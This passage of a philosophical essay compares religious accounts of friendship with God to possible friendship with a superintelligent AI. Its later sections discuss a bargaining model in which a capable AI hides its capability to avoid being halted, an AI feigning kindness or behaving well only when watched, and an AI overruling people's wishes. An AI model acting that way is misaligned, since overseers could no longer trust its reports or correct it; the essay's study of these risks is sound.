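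In the best kind of friendship Aristotle describes, friends love each other for their good character, so their love is not agape. Nygren spoke freely of fellowship with God but denied that it was friendship, because he held that God's love is sovereign, meaning that it starts entirely with God and nobody can earn it. He wrote that Aquinas's attempt to show that love of God is friendship was "doomed to failure". Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher, had been just as harsh about friendship between human beings. He thought a true lover would regard even the wish for love in return as a contamination.

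Nygren's view fits well with aseity, since a God who needs nothing can love people who have nothing to offer him. Similarly, a blood donor gives without asking who will receive her blood or whether they deserve it. People admire her for that, but nobody would call her and the patient friends.

Paul Wadell, whom Cowley quotes, objects that loving people regardless of what they do is different from loving them regardless of who they are. If God loved people in the second way, one person would suit him as well as another. This is a little unfair to Nygren, because love can be for a particular person without depending on that person's merits. A mother does not love her newborn for his merits, but she would not accept another baby in his place.

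A better reply accepts much of what Nygren says. Aquinas also held that God's love comes first, and in his commentary on John he says God makes the disciples lovers by loving them. Cowley calls the result a "derivative equality", because it depends on what God has done. Aquinas can therefore agree with Nygren about how God's love begins, and add that God also wants people to love him back. If a man pays a stranger's rent and the two later become friends, the friendship does not make his gift less generous.

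Edward Vacek, another defender of friendship whom Cowley cites, complains that writers describe agape as doing people good without being affected by them. He is right that friends affect each other, but nobody can affect Aquinas's God, so his complaint is as much a problem for Aquinas as it is for Nygren.

### Murphy on God's reasons to keep his distance

Nygren thought that God ignores people's worth. The American philosopher Mark Murphy argues that God's own worth gives God a reason to stay away from people. He makes this argument in *Précis of Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2023), a summary of his 2021 book.

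Murphy starts from the work of Rudolf Otto, a German scholar of religion who held that what is holy both attracts and repels. In Murphy's version, a person in the presence of something holy longs to be close to it but feels out of place there. God is holy because both responses to him are fitting. Murphy thinks they can be fitting for every possible creature only if God is absolutely perfect, since otherwise some creature might come near enough to God's level to feel at home with him.

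The next premise is that God has some reason to avoid all creatures, because he surpasses them in every respect. Similarly, a great tennis player has some reason not to play a championship match against a beginner, because it would be beneath her. God's reason is stronger the closer the relationship is and the more limited the creature. In Murphy's view, God enters a close relationship with a creature even by creating it or letting it know him.

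Finally, Murphy distinguishes two kinds of reason. A rational person must act on a "requiring" reason unless he has an adequate reason not to. A "justifying" reason makes an action reasonable but not obligatory. The danger of a burning house gives a passer-by a requiring reason to stay outside. If a stranger's dog is trapped inside, he has a justifying reason to go in, but it would not be irrational to stay out. Murphy thinks that holiness gives God requiring reasons to keep his distance, while love gives him only justifying reasons to come closer.

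God could therefore have remained alone without any fault. Murphy, who is a Christian, believes that God instead made the world, became human and died for people. He calls this humility, meaning a readiness not to insist on one's status. In *The Difference Holiness Makes* (Murphy 2023), a reply to his critics, he writes that God went to "humiliating and nearly unthinkable lengths" to bring people into friendship. He therefore accepts that people can be God's friends and denies only that God owed them this. Aristotle thought the distance between God and people made such a friendship impossible, whereas Murphy thinks it makes the friendship unfitting but that God can choose it anyway.

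Yadav (2023), in *All Shall Love Me and Despair! Murphy on Divine Holiness*, objects that some close relationships require inequality. A father does nothing beneath him when he teaches his daughter to tie her shoes, though he would insult his wife by offering her the same lesson. Murphy replies that teaching can be beneath a teacher if the gap is wide enough, and imagines a superb expert with a hopelessly ignorant student who barely tries. But the example is persuasive largely because the student is lazy. A Nobel prizewinner who explains magnets to an eager five-year-old is not lowering herself.

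Yadav has the stronger argument, but the examples show closeness rather than friendship, since a teacher does not confide in a small child.

In *Wholly Good, Holy God*, Cuneo and Strabbing (2023) argue that a gap in worth is not by itself a reason for distance. It is not unfitting to feed the hummingbird that visits your window. Justin Verlander, a baseball star, could play in a charity game with amateurs without demeaning himself. But joining a mediocre minor-league team would usually be beneath him, because it would suggest that he was no better than his team-mates. Cuneo and Strabbing conclude that status is a reason for distance only when closeness would express something false about the gap, and that God's becoming human expresses nothing false about it.

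Murphy replies that people and hummingbirds are roughly equal in status as creatures. He also suspects that Verlander's status does give him a reason to refuse, but that human beings have good reasons not to act on it, such as solidarity with each other.

Cuneo and Strabbing's test seems right for closeness in general, but its implications for friendship are less clear. If friends must be equals, as Aelred thought, then God would express something false by calling a person his friend. Jesus guards against this in John's Gospel. On the same evening that he calls the disciples friends, he also tells them that they are right to call him Lord.

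### Could God have chosen otherwise?

Yadav also worries that Murphy's God might never have loved anyone. If a nobleman drops coins from his carriage while passing through a poor village, the villagers will be glad of the money, but they have little reason to be grateful to him unless the act shows that he wishes them well. Yadav thinks that God's kindness, as Murphy describes it, reveals just as little about God.

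Murphy answers that an act is loving if it is done for someone's good and for that person's sake, whether or not it comes from a settled character. God could have been more aloof, but he could not have hated creatures, because they are good and his holiness prevents him from intending evil. He has also now committed himself to people forever.

Murphy's account suits friendship better than Yadav allows, because Murphy's God agrees to the friendship as freely as anyone could. Parents ought to love their children, but nobody has a duty to be your friend, and part of the pleasure of having a friend is that they did not have to like you.

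It would still be uncomfortable to have a friend who was always aware of having stooped. Yadav compares Murphy's God to someone who accepts a marriage proposal and then demands regular ceremonies to remind the other partner of being inferior. He is criticizing Murphy's view that Israel's rituals partly express people's unfitness to be near God. In *God's Things*, Fleischacker gives a Jewish account in which ritual has almost the opposite purpose. As Murphy reports it, God sets certain things apart so that he and people can have a personal relationship. The Sabbath would then serve less to keep people at a distance than to give them time with God, like an evening that a couple keeps free for each other.

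In *God of Holy Love*, Rutledge and Wessling (2023) accept that holiness gives God reasons for distance, but think that love gives him requiring reasons too. They follow the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, who argued that the best love does not depend on comparisons. Something is wrong with a man who loves his wife mainly because she is more attractive than the other women available. If God loves people for what is good in them, it should not matter how far they fall short of him.

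Murphy objects that God's kindness would then be predictable, whereas Christians have always found it astonishing. He compares himself to a man who hates yogurt but eats it for his health. Saying that the man likes yogurt would make his eating it easier to predict, but would not explain why it was surprising. The argument is ingenious, but people can marvel at things they fully expected, as friends do when they see parents love a newborn child, even though most parents do.

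### Schellenberg and the God who does not appear

Murphy thinks a holy God would stay hidden unless he had a reason not to, but the Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg thinks a loving God would not stay hidden at all. *The God Who Reveals* traces his argument to his 1993 book, *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason*. Schellenberg argues that if God exists, he is perfectly loving, and so is always open to a personal relationship with anyone capable of one. But nobody can knowingly have a relationship with someone they do not believe exists. God would therefore make sure that everyone who had not shut him out believed that he exists. Yet some people have searched sincerely for God and found nothing, and others have never heard of him. Schellenberg concludes that there is no such God.

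The argument is about love, but it applies even more clearly to friendship. Aristotle said that friends must know of each other's goodwill, and a sincere unbeliever cannot know of God's.

Miyazaki (2026) replies in *Asymmetry in Divine Love* that perfect love does not need a conscious response. Aristotle himself mentions mothers who love their children even when the children do not know who their mothers are. Jesus told his followers to love their enemies, who may never love them back. God can therefore love unbelievers perfectly, and they are always related to him, whether they know it or not, because he keeps them in existence.

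Miyazaki is right that people can be loved without noticing it, but they can't be friends with someone without knowing it. The comparison also leaves Schellenberg's main question open, because a mother who could introduce herself to her grown-up daughter and never did would owe her an explanation. Miyazaki argues that God "cannot simply make Himself available" because he is not one being among others. But this argument would also rule out something Miyazaki believes, that God made himself intelligible to people by becoming human.

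In *The Hiddenness of God* (2018), the American philosopher Michael Rea argues instead that Schellenberg has no right to expect God to behave like an ideal human lover. Anderson (2019) sets out two arguments for this in a review of the same title. The first is that God is transcendent, so human concepts that he has not revealed apply to him only by analogy, if at all. People therefore cannot work out what God's love is like by imagining the best possible parent, and a silence that would be cruel in a father might not be cruel in God.

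Rea's second argument does not rely on transcendence. He takes ideal love to be an unlimited desire for the beloved's good or for union with her. But people admire a person less if he gives up all his own interests to serve others, and God is a person too. God may have projects that have nothing to do with human beings, and may sometimes put them first. Rea concludes that God's love is perfect without being ideal in this sense.

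This might seem to help the case for friendship, since most people would rather have a friend with a life of her own than one who thinks only of them. But Panchuk, in *The Hiddenness of God, by Michael C. Rea*, suspects that people who call God's love ideal mean that he loves them as he should, not that he loves them without limit. Love also requires a minimum of care, which some parents fail to give their children while they serve the homeless or work for peace in a war zone. When children whose most basic needs were neglected in this way grow up, they complain that they got too little, not that their parents had other interests. Green (2020), in *Michael C. Rea, The Hiddenness of God*, adds that Rea here infers what God is like from what human persons are like, just after warning against such reasoning.

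### What "friend" would still mean

Rea's case therefore rests mainly on transcendence. But Panchuk suggests that if transcendence makes God's love so unlike human love, it might be better to call it "shlove". Such love may be very good, and more than people deserve, but it is not what many of them hoped for.

The same goes for friendship. When a woman says that Priya is her friend, you can guess that Priya answers her messages and would worry if she disappeared, but you learn very little if she says that God is her friend and that nobody can say how such a friend would behave. Aquinas also thought that "love" applies to God by analogy, but he said that God's friends share his happiness. Even the Ash'arites, who reduced God's love to a will to reward, told believers what they could expect from it. Rea's first argument answers Schellenberg only to the extent that people do not know what to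 expect from God's love, and that same uncertainty makes it less comforting to call God a friend.

Rea makes an exception for what God has revealed, and the Bible does call people God's friends. Green doubts that this helps much, because a revelation has to use words whose meaning people already know.

Rea addresses this difficulty in the second half of his book, where he argues that a hidden God can still be loving. He says that anyone can have a relationship with God just by trying to, even without a concept of God. People who are angry with God can take part in such a relationship by protesting, as Job did. Rea also thinks that experiences of God are more common than people suppose, because they are experiences of ordinary natural events, shaped by what a person already believes. In Anderson's summary, for example, Moses heard God on Mount Sinai by hearing thunder.

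According to Green, Rea holds that God treats everyone alike and so does not cause special experiences for particular people. On this view, God did not really answer Job, who only experienced a whirlwind as an answer. Green remarks that Moses might have responded to the same whirlwind by writing down more laws. In Exodus, God speaks to Moses as a man speaks to his friend, and friends tell each other things they would not tell just anyone.

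## Which of these answers could apply to a superintelligent AI

Hardly anyone has asked whether people could be friends with a superintelligent AI as Abraham was friends with God. Such an AI would far surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking. Some authors have compared it with God, and others have asked whether an AI can be a friend at all. None of them applies the religious answers to the disparity problem to an AI, so we can only infer whether each answer would work from what it assumes.

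### The comparisons so far

*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026), by the computer scientist Md Zahidul Islam, comes closest to addressing this question, though it explains why chatbots such as ChatGPT can feel like friends. A patient chatbot does well by both Epicurean and Confucian standards. For Epicureans, a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear, and a return of goodwill may not be strictly necessary. Confucian ethics accepts unequal bonds and judges goodwill by steady conduct, since nobody can inspect another's intentions.

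But he argues that a real friend must be a moral agent, with consciousness, intentions and accountability, and he finds the same requirements in all three religions. Moral agency is based on intention, free choice and covenant in Jewish thought, on the image of God in Christian thought, and on a soul that answers to God in Islamic thought. In his view, a chatbot has none of these and produces caring words by predicting which word is likely to come next.

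That last point is weaker than he thinks, because describing people's nerve cells would not show that they don't care about each other. Requiring accountability for friendship is also awkward in these religions, since God is accountable to nobody. His case is stronger on consciousness and intention, which believers do attribute to God.

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, matches the traditional attributes of God with those of a superintelligence. Immense computing power corresponds to omnipotence, access to data to omniscience, and connected devices to omnipresence. An AI that develops a distinct personality corresponds to a God with whom people can have a personal relationship. The Quran says that God is closer to a person than his jugular vein, and Uyar remarks that an AI with biometric sensors might literally be closer. But physical closeness does not make something a friend, as a pacemaker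 shows. Uyar's main concern is that people will come to think such an AI is infallible.

Two papers in the journal *Zygon* consider what kind of being an AI might become. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, the theologian Dorobantu (2022) doubts that even a conscious AI would clearly be a person. It would have unfamiliar senses and needs and complete access to its own memory, and a second might seem to it like most of an hour. It might act human only so that people could understand it. Clocksin (2023) is more hopeful. In *Guidelines for Computational Modeling of Friendship*, he asks what a robot would need in order to take part in friendships, and borrows from Cicero and Aelred the idea that friends agree about what matters most to them. But he has in mind robots that people would accept as equals in society, so the disparity problem hardly arises.

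### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it were benevolent. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does.

An AI might ask people what they want and listen to their answers, but Sparrow replies that power must also be "hostage to reason", so that people can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. He expects that people would try to please it, as cats and dogs please whoever feeds them. Crook similarly suspected that friends of the powerful depend on them too much to speak frankly.

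Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument also counts against God. A kind God could still interfere at will, people cannot remove him, and they are not his equals. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck prefers to deny that people should want complete freedom. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could act against people's wishes would stop them, and he thinks that future is better than one in which nothing could stop them. Parents may likewise overrule their children. But he is not confident that a superintelligence would be good enough to have this power.

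Luck gives people a reason to accept a ruler, but not enough reason to call the ruler a friend. Parents and children often become friends only after the children outgrow their parents' authority, and people might never outgrow the authority of a superintelligence.

Sparrow's standard seems stricter than friendship requires. Moses could not have overthrown God, yet he told God directly that God was wrong. Moses could be frank because he trusted God to be just, and people would need a similar reason to be frank with an AI.

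### Where the comparison with God fails

People would have made the AI, which reverses the roles of creator and creature. Al-Ghazali and Aquinas had to explain how a person can love God freely if God put the love there. Engineers who built an AI to be friendly would face the same question about its friendliness. Dorobantu suggests that they might partly understand God's dilemma of making something free while being responsible for everything that went into it.

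Sparrow doubts that a machine with built-in limits on its desires would count as an agent. Luck answers that God cannot want to do evil, and that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, though they are certainly agents. That is a good answer, but an AI would not choose anyone as a friend merely by being designed to like everybody.

The AI would also be finite, like Aristotle's gods and unlike the God who made everything from nothing. Aristotle's remedy of proportionate love and his objection that some gaps are too large for friendship would at least make sense, because humans and the AI could be measured on one scale. Dorobantu reports an argument by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks that people could not tell an infinite God from one just big enough to run the universe. Wilks may be right, but a finite being could still make mistakes.

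It is hard to explain how people could give anything back in friendship to a God who lacks nothing. This would be easy to explain with a finite AI if it needed things such as electricity, computer chips and people to maintain them. People could provide what it needed, at least until it could get it elsewhere.

A superintelligent AI would not be good by definition either. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God, in which perfect goodness follows from omniscience and perfect freedom. Such a God knows which action is best and, being perfectly free, has no irrational impulse to do anything else. Intelligence alone would not give an AI this freedom. The AI might know what was best for people and still pursue some other goal that its makers had given it by mistake.

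Writers disagree about whether an AI could have any moral status. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), the theologian Ted Peters writes that the answer depends on whether it could become a self with goals of its own. He asks whether forcing such a self to share human values would amount to slavery. He also quotes Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, who calls it a category error to treat AI as a person. If Herzfeld is right about future systems too, there would be no second party to a friendship, so the religious answers can be tested only on the assumption that she is wrong.

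### Promises, plans and protests

God's covenant with Abraham limits what God, the stronger party, may do. An AI could accept such limits without being divine, as human kings have done by treaty. But something has to hold the stronger party to its word. No one could enforce God's promise, so Abraham had to rely on God's faithfulness.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to ask how long people could do well out of an AI that did not care about them. Such an AI would give them resources only for what they added to its output or to avoid the damage they could do. A deal can leave people better off than before AI only if

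*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

Here *x* is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and *γ* is the damage people could do if the deal broke down, relative to that output.

Suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources and can do no damage. If the AI could produce 70 per cent as much alone as with their help, it would be willing to give them as much as 30 per cent of the resources, and both sides could gain. Once it could produce 90 per cent as much alone, it would give them at most 10 per cent, which is less than they need. This resembles Aristotle's friendship of usefulness, which lasts only as long as the advantage does.

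Others disagree about how much being useful to an AI would protect people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that no third party could enforce an agreement, but argues that a selfish AI would still have reason to limit what it takes from people. If several AIs were rivals, people could flee from one that took too much, and it would lose their future work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is less hopeful. A predator must leave some of its prey alive, but the paper compares AI to an invasive species, because developers design it to do the work people do now. The first argument is sound as long as an AI wants what people produce, and Mohseni's model shows what happens once it no longer does.

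Mohseni therefore recommends that people build devices to commit an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. After that, only another AI or a constraint inside the first one could enforce the terms. In either case, people would be relying on the character of an AI, much as Abraham relied on God's.

God also told Abraham what he was planning, and Jesus called his disciples friends because he had told them everything. An AI could disclose its plans too, but people would have to know that it was telling the truth. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to seem less capable, even if it means them well. The result assumes that such AIs are fairly rare and that hiding their capability has little downside for them. So the threat of being halted, which makes promises enforceable, can also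 make disclosure less honest. Mohseni's remedy is not to base the decision to halt on capability alone.

A right to protest applies most easily to a superintelligent AI, because it requires only that the AI listen and that a good objection can change what it does. God met both conditions when Moses protested over the golden calf. With an AI, people would be wise to want a veto as well, since they could not assume that the AI would be just.

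These arrangements might make an AI safe to deal with. Friendship would need affection too, and no treaty can supply that.

### Real and apparent goodness

Aquinas thought that people can wish God well by being glad that he is as good as he is. They could be glad for an AI only if things could go well or badly for it, so being glad for an AI with no experiences would make no sense. If it does have experiences, wishing it well is simpler than wishing God well, because people could wish it something it lacks and perhaps help provide it.

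Scotus's view that friendship rests on moral worth looks even more promising, since it does not require friends to be alike. On this view, Dorobantu's worry that an AI would be radically strange would matter less, because you can admire someone's honesty without understanding how she experiences time.

Friendship with a superintelligent AI would require its honesty to be real. Dorobantu notes that every test anyone has thought of for AI measures outward behaviour. People also judge each other by behaviour, which usually works because few people can pretend to be kind for thirty years. A superintelligence might do so easily, and it would have a motive if it wanted people's trust. Believers do not have this difficulty with God, because they take goodness to be part of what he is.

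*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes testing an AI by how it treats weaker agents, including simpler ones that it creates. The test is modeled on how people treat animals. The idea is sensible, much like judging a dinner guest by how he speaks to the waiter, but a superintelligent AI could realize that it is being watched and behave well for that reason.

The companies that sell AI may also have reasons to make it seem a better friend than it is. In *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, Wiseman (2025) fears that a product tailored to each customer's values will tell people what they want to hear. Plutarch would have called such a product a flatterer. A spiritual companion, whom some Christians call a soul friend, is supposed to challenge people. Wiseman is writing about chatbots and allows that some other technology might do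 better.

A truly good AI that people admired would be their friend only if it also cared about them in return. According to Mohseni, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Such care would be love, but it would not be enough for friendship, since a mother and her baby are not yet friends.

### Raising people up or coming down to them

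For Aquinas, God brings people closer through grace, by giving them a share in his own love. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be to make people more intelligent. Peters discusses the theologian Braden Molhoek's proposal that a computer implant in the brain might one day help people deliberate about right and wrong and make better decisions. Since an AI is finite, people could in principle improve enough to become its equals, but grace never makes a creature equal to God.

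Raising someone to the AI's intellectual level with an implant would differ from the raising Aquinas describes, however, because charity in his account does not depend on intelligence. A person of low intelligence can have more charity than a professor. The implant might make someone the AI's intellectual equal without making either of them fonder of the other.

Improving a person with an implant would also again raise Aquinas's objection to Peter Lombard, that a love which is not the person's own act is not that person's love. If the implant made the decision and the person only carried it out, the AI would be agreeing with itself. The improvement would have to become the person's own, like a language she has learned to think in. If it changed her enough, Aristotle would ask whether the AI had befriended her or replaced her with someone else.

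Christians believe that God also came down, by becoming human. An AI could imitate this to some extent by living in a robot body among people, sharing their work and learning what they worry about. Dorobantu mentions the mathematician John Puddefoot's suggestion that God may have become human because there was no other way to know what being human is like. Puddefoot also thought that a robot with humanlike intelligence would have to grow, feel pain and be "condemned one day to die".

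The last condition is the hardest to meet. An AI with a copy of itself stored elsewhere could lose its robot body and carry on, like a rich man who lives on the minimum wage for a month and then goes home. He may learn a lot and even make friends, but he has not taken the risks his neighbours take. Jesus could lay down his life for his friends because he could die. An AI could share people's condition to that extent only if its makers, or the AI itself, gave up the copies.

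It is also unclear whom people would be befriending. The disciples befriended one person, Christ, but if one AI ran ten thousand robots at once, your robot friend and your neighbour's might be the same friend, or parts of a system that was not a friend to anyone in particular.

### Trusting a plan that nobody can check

On Aquinas's account, a woman who is God's friend can accept a drought she does not understand. Her trust depends entirely on God being perfectly good and never mistaken. Otherwise, she would have no reason to assume the drought served a good purpose.

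To show the danger, Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others. It announces a list of a hundred people who must die tomorrow for the sake of future generations, but it cannot explain why in terms anyone understands. Some people conclude that if it decided this, it must know something. Uyar calls a society that reasons like this a "technocratic theocracy".

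They reason as the trusting woman does, but about something that might be wrong. A record of success justifies some trust. Patients let a surgeon operate without following every step, but they trust her only as far as her record goes, and they can stop. They can also ask for a second opinion, and a court can examine what went wrong. But if a hundred people were killed, any review would come too late to help them.

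As Mohseni reports, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which is uncertain what they are, so that it "will defer to human control actions". This would reverse the relationship, because the stronger party would conform to the will of the weaker without fully knowing it. Russell's approach is safer than asking people to trust the machine blindly, but it makes the machine more like a servant than a friend.

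Believers have a further objection, which would stand even if the AI were usually right. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, warns people against turning to AI for the meaning and fulfilment that they can find only in God. It says that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry (reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3*, 2025), and that AI may prove "even more seductive than traditional idols" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An AI can answer people, unlike the idols in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak.

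Jews and Muslims have the same reason to object, since both religions forbid giving anything else the trust and worship that belong to God. This still allows some kinds of friendship with an AI, because a believer could make an agreement with one, argue with it or even grow fond of it without treating it as God, just as she can with a human being. She would commit idolatry if she gave up her own judgment completely and accepted the AI's decisions only because they came from the AI. The Israelites did something similar when they credited the golden calf, which they had just made, with bringing them out of Egypt.
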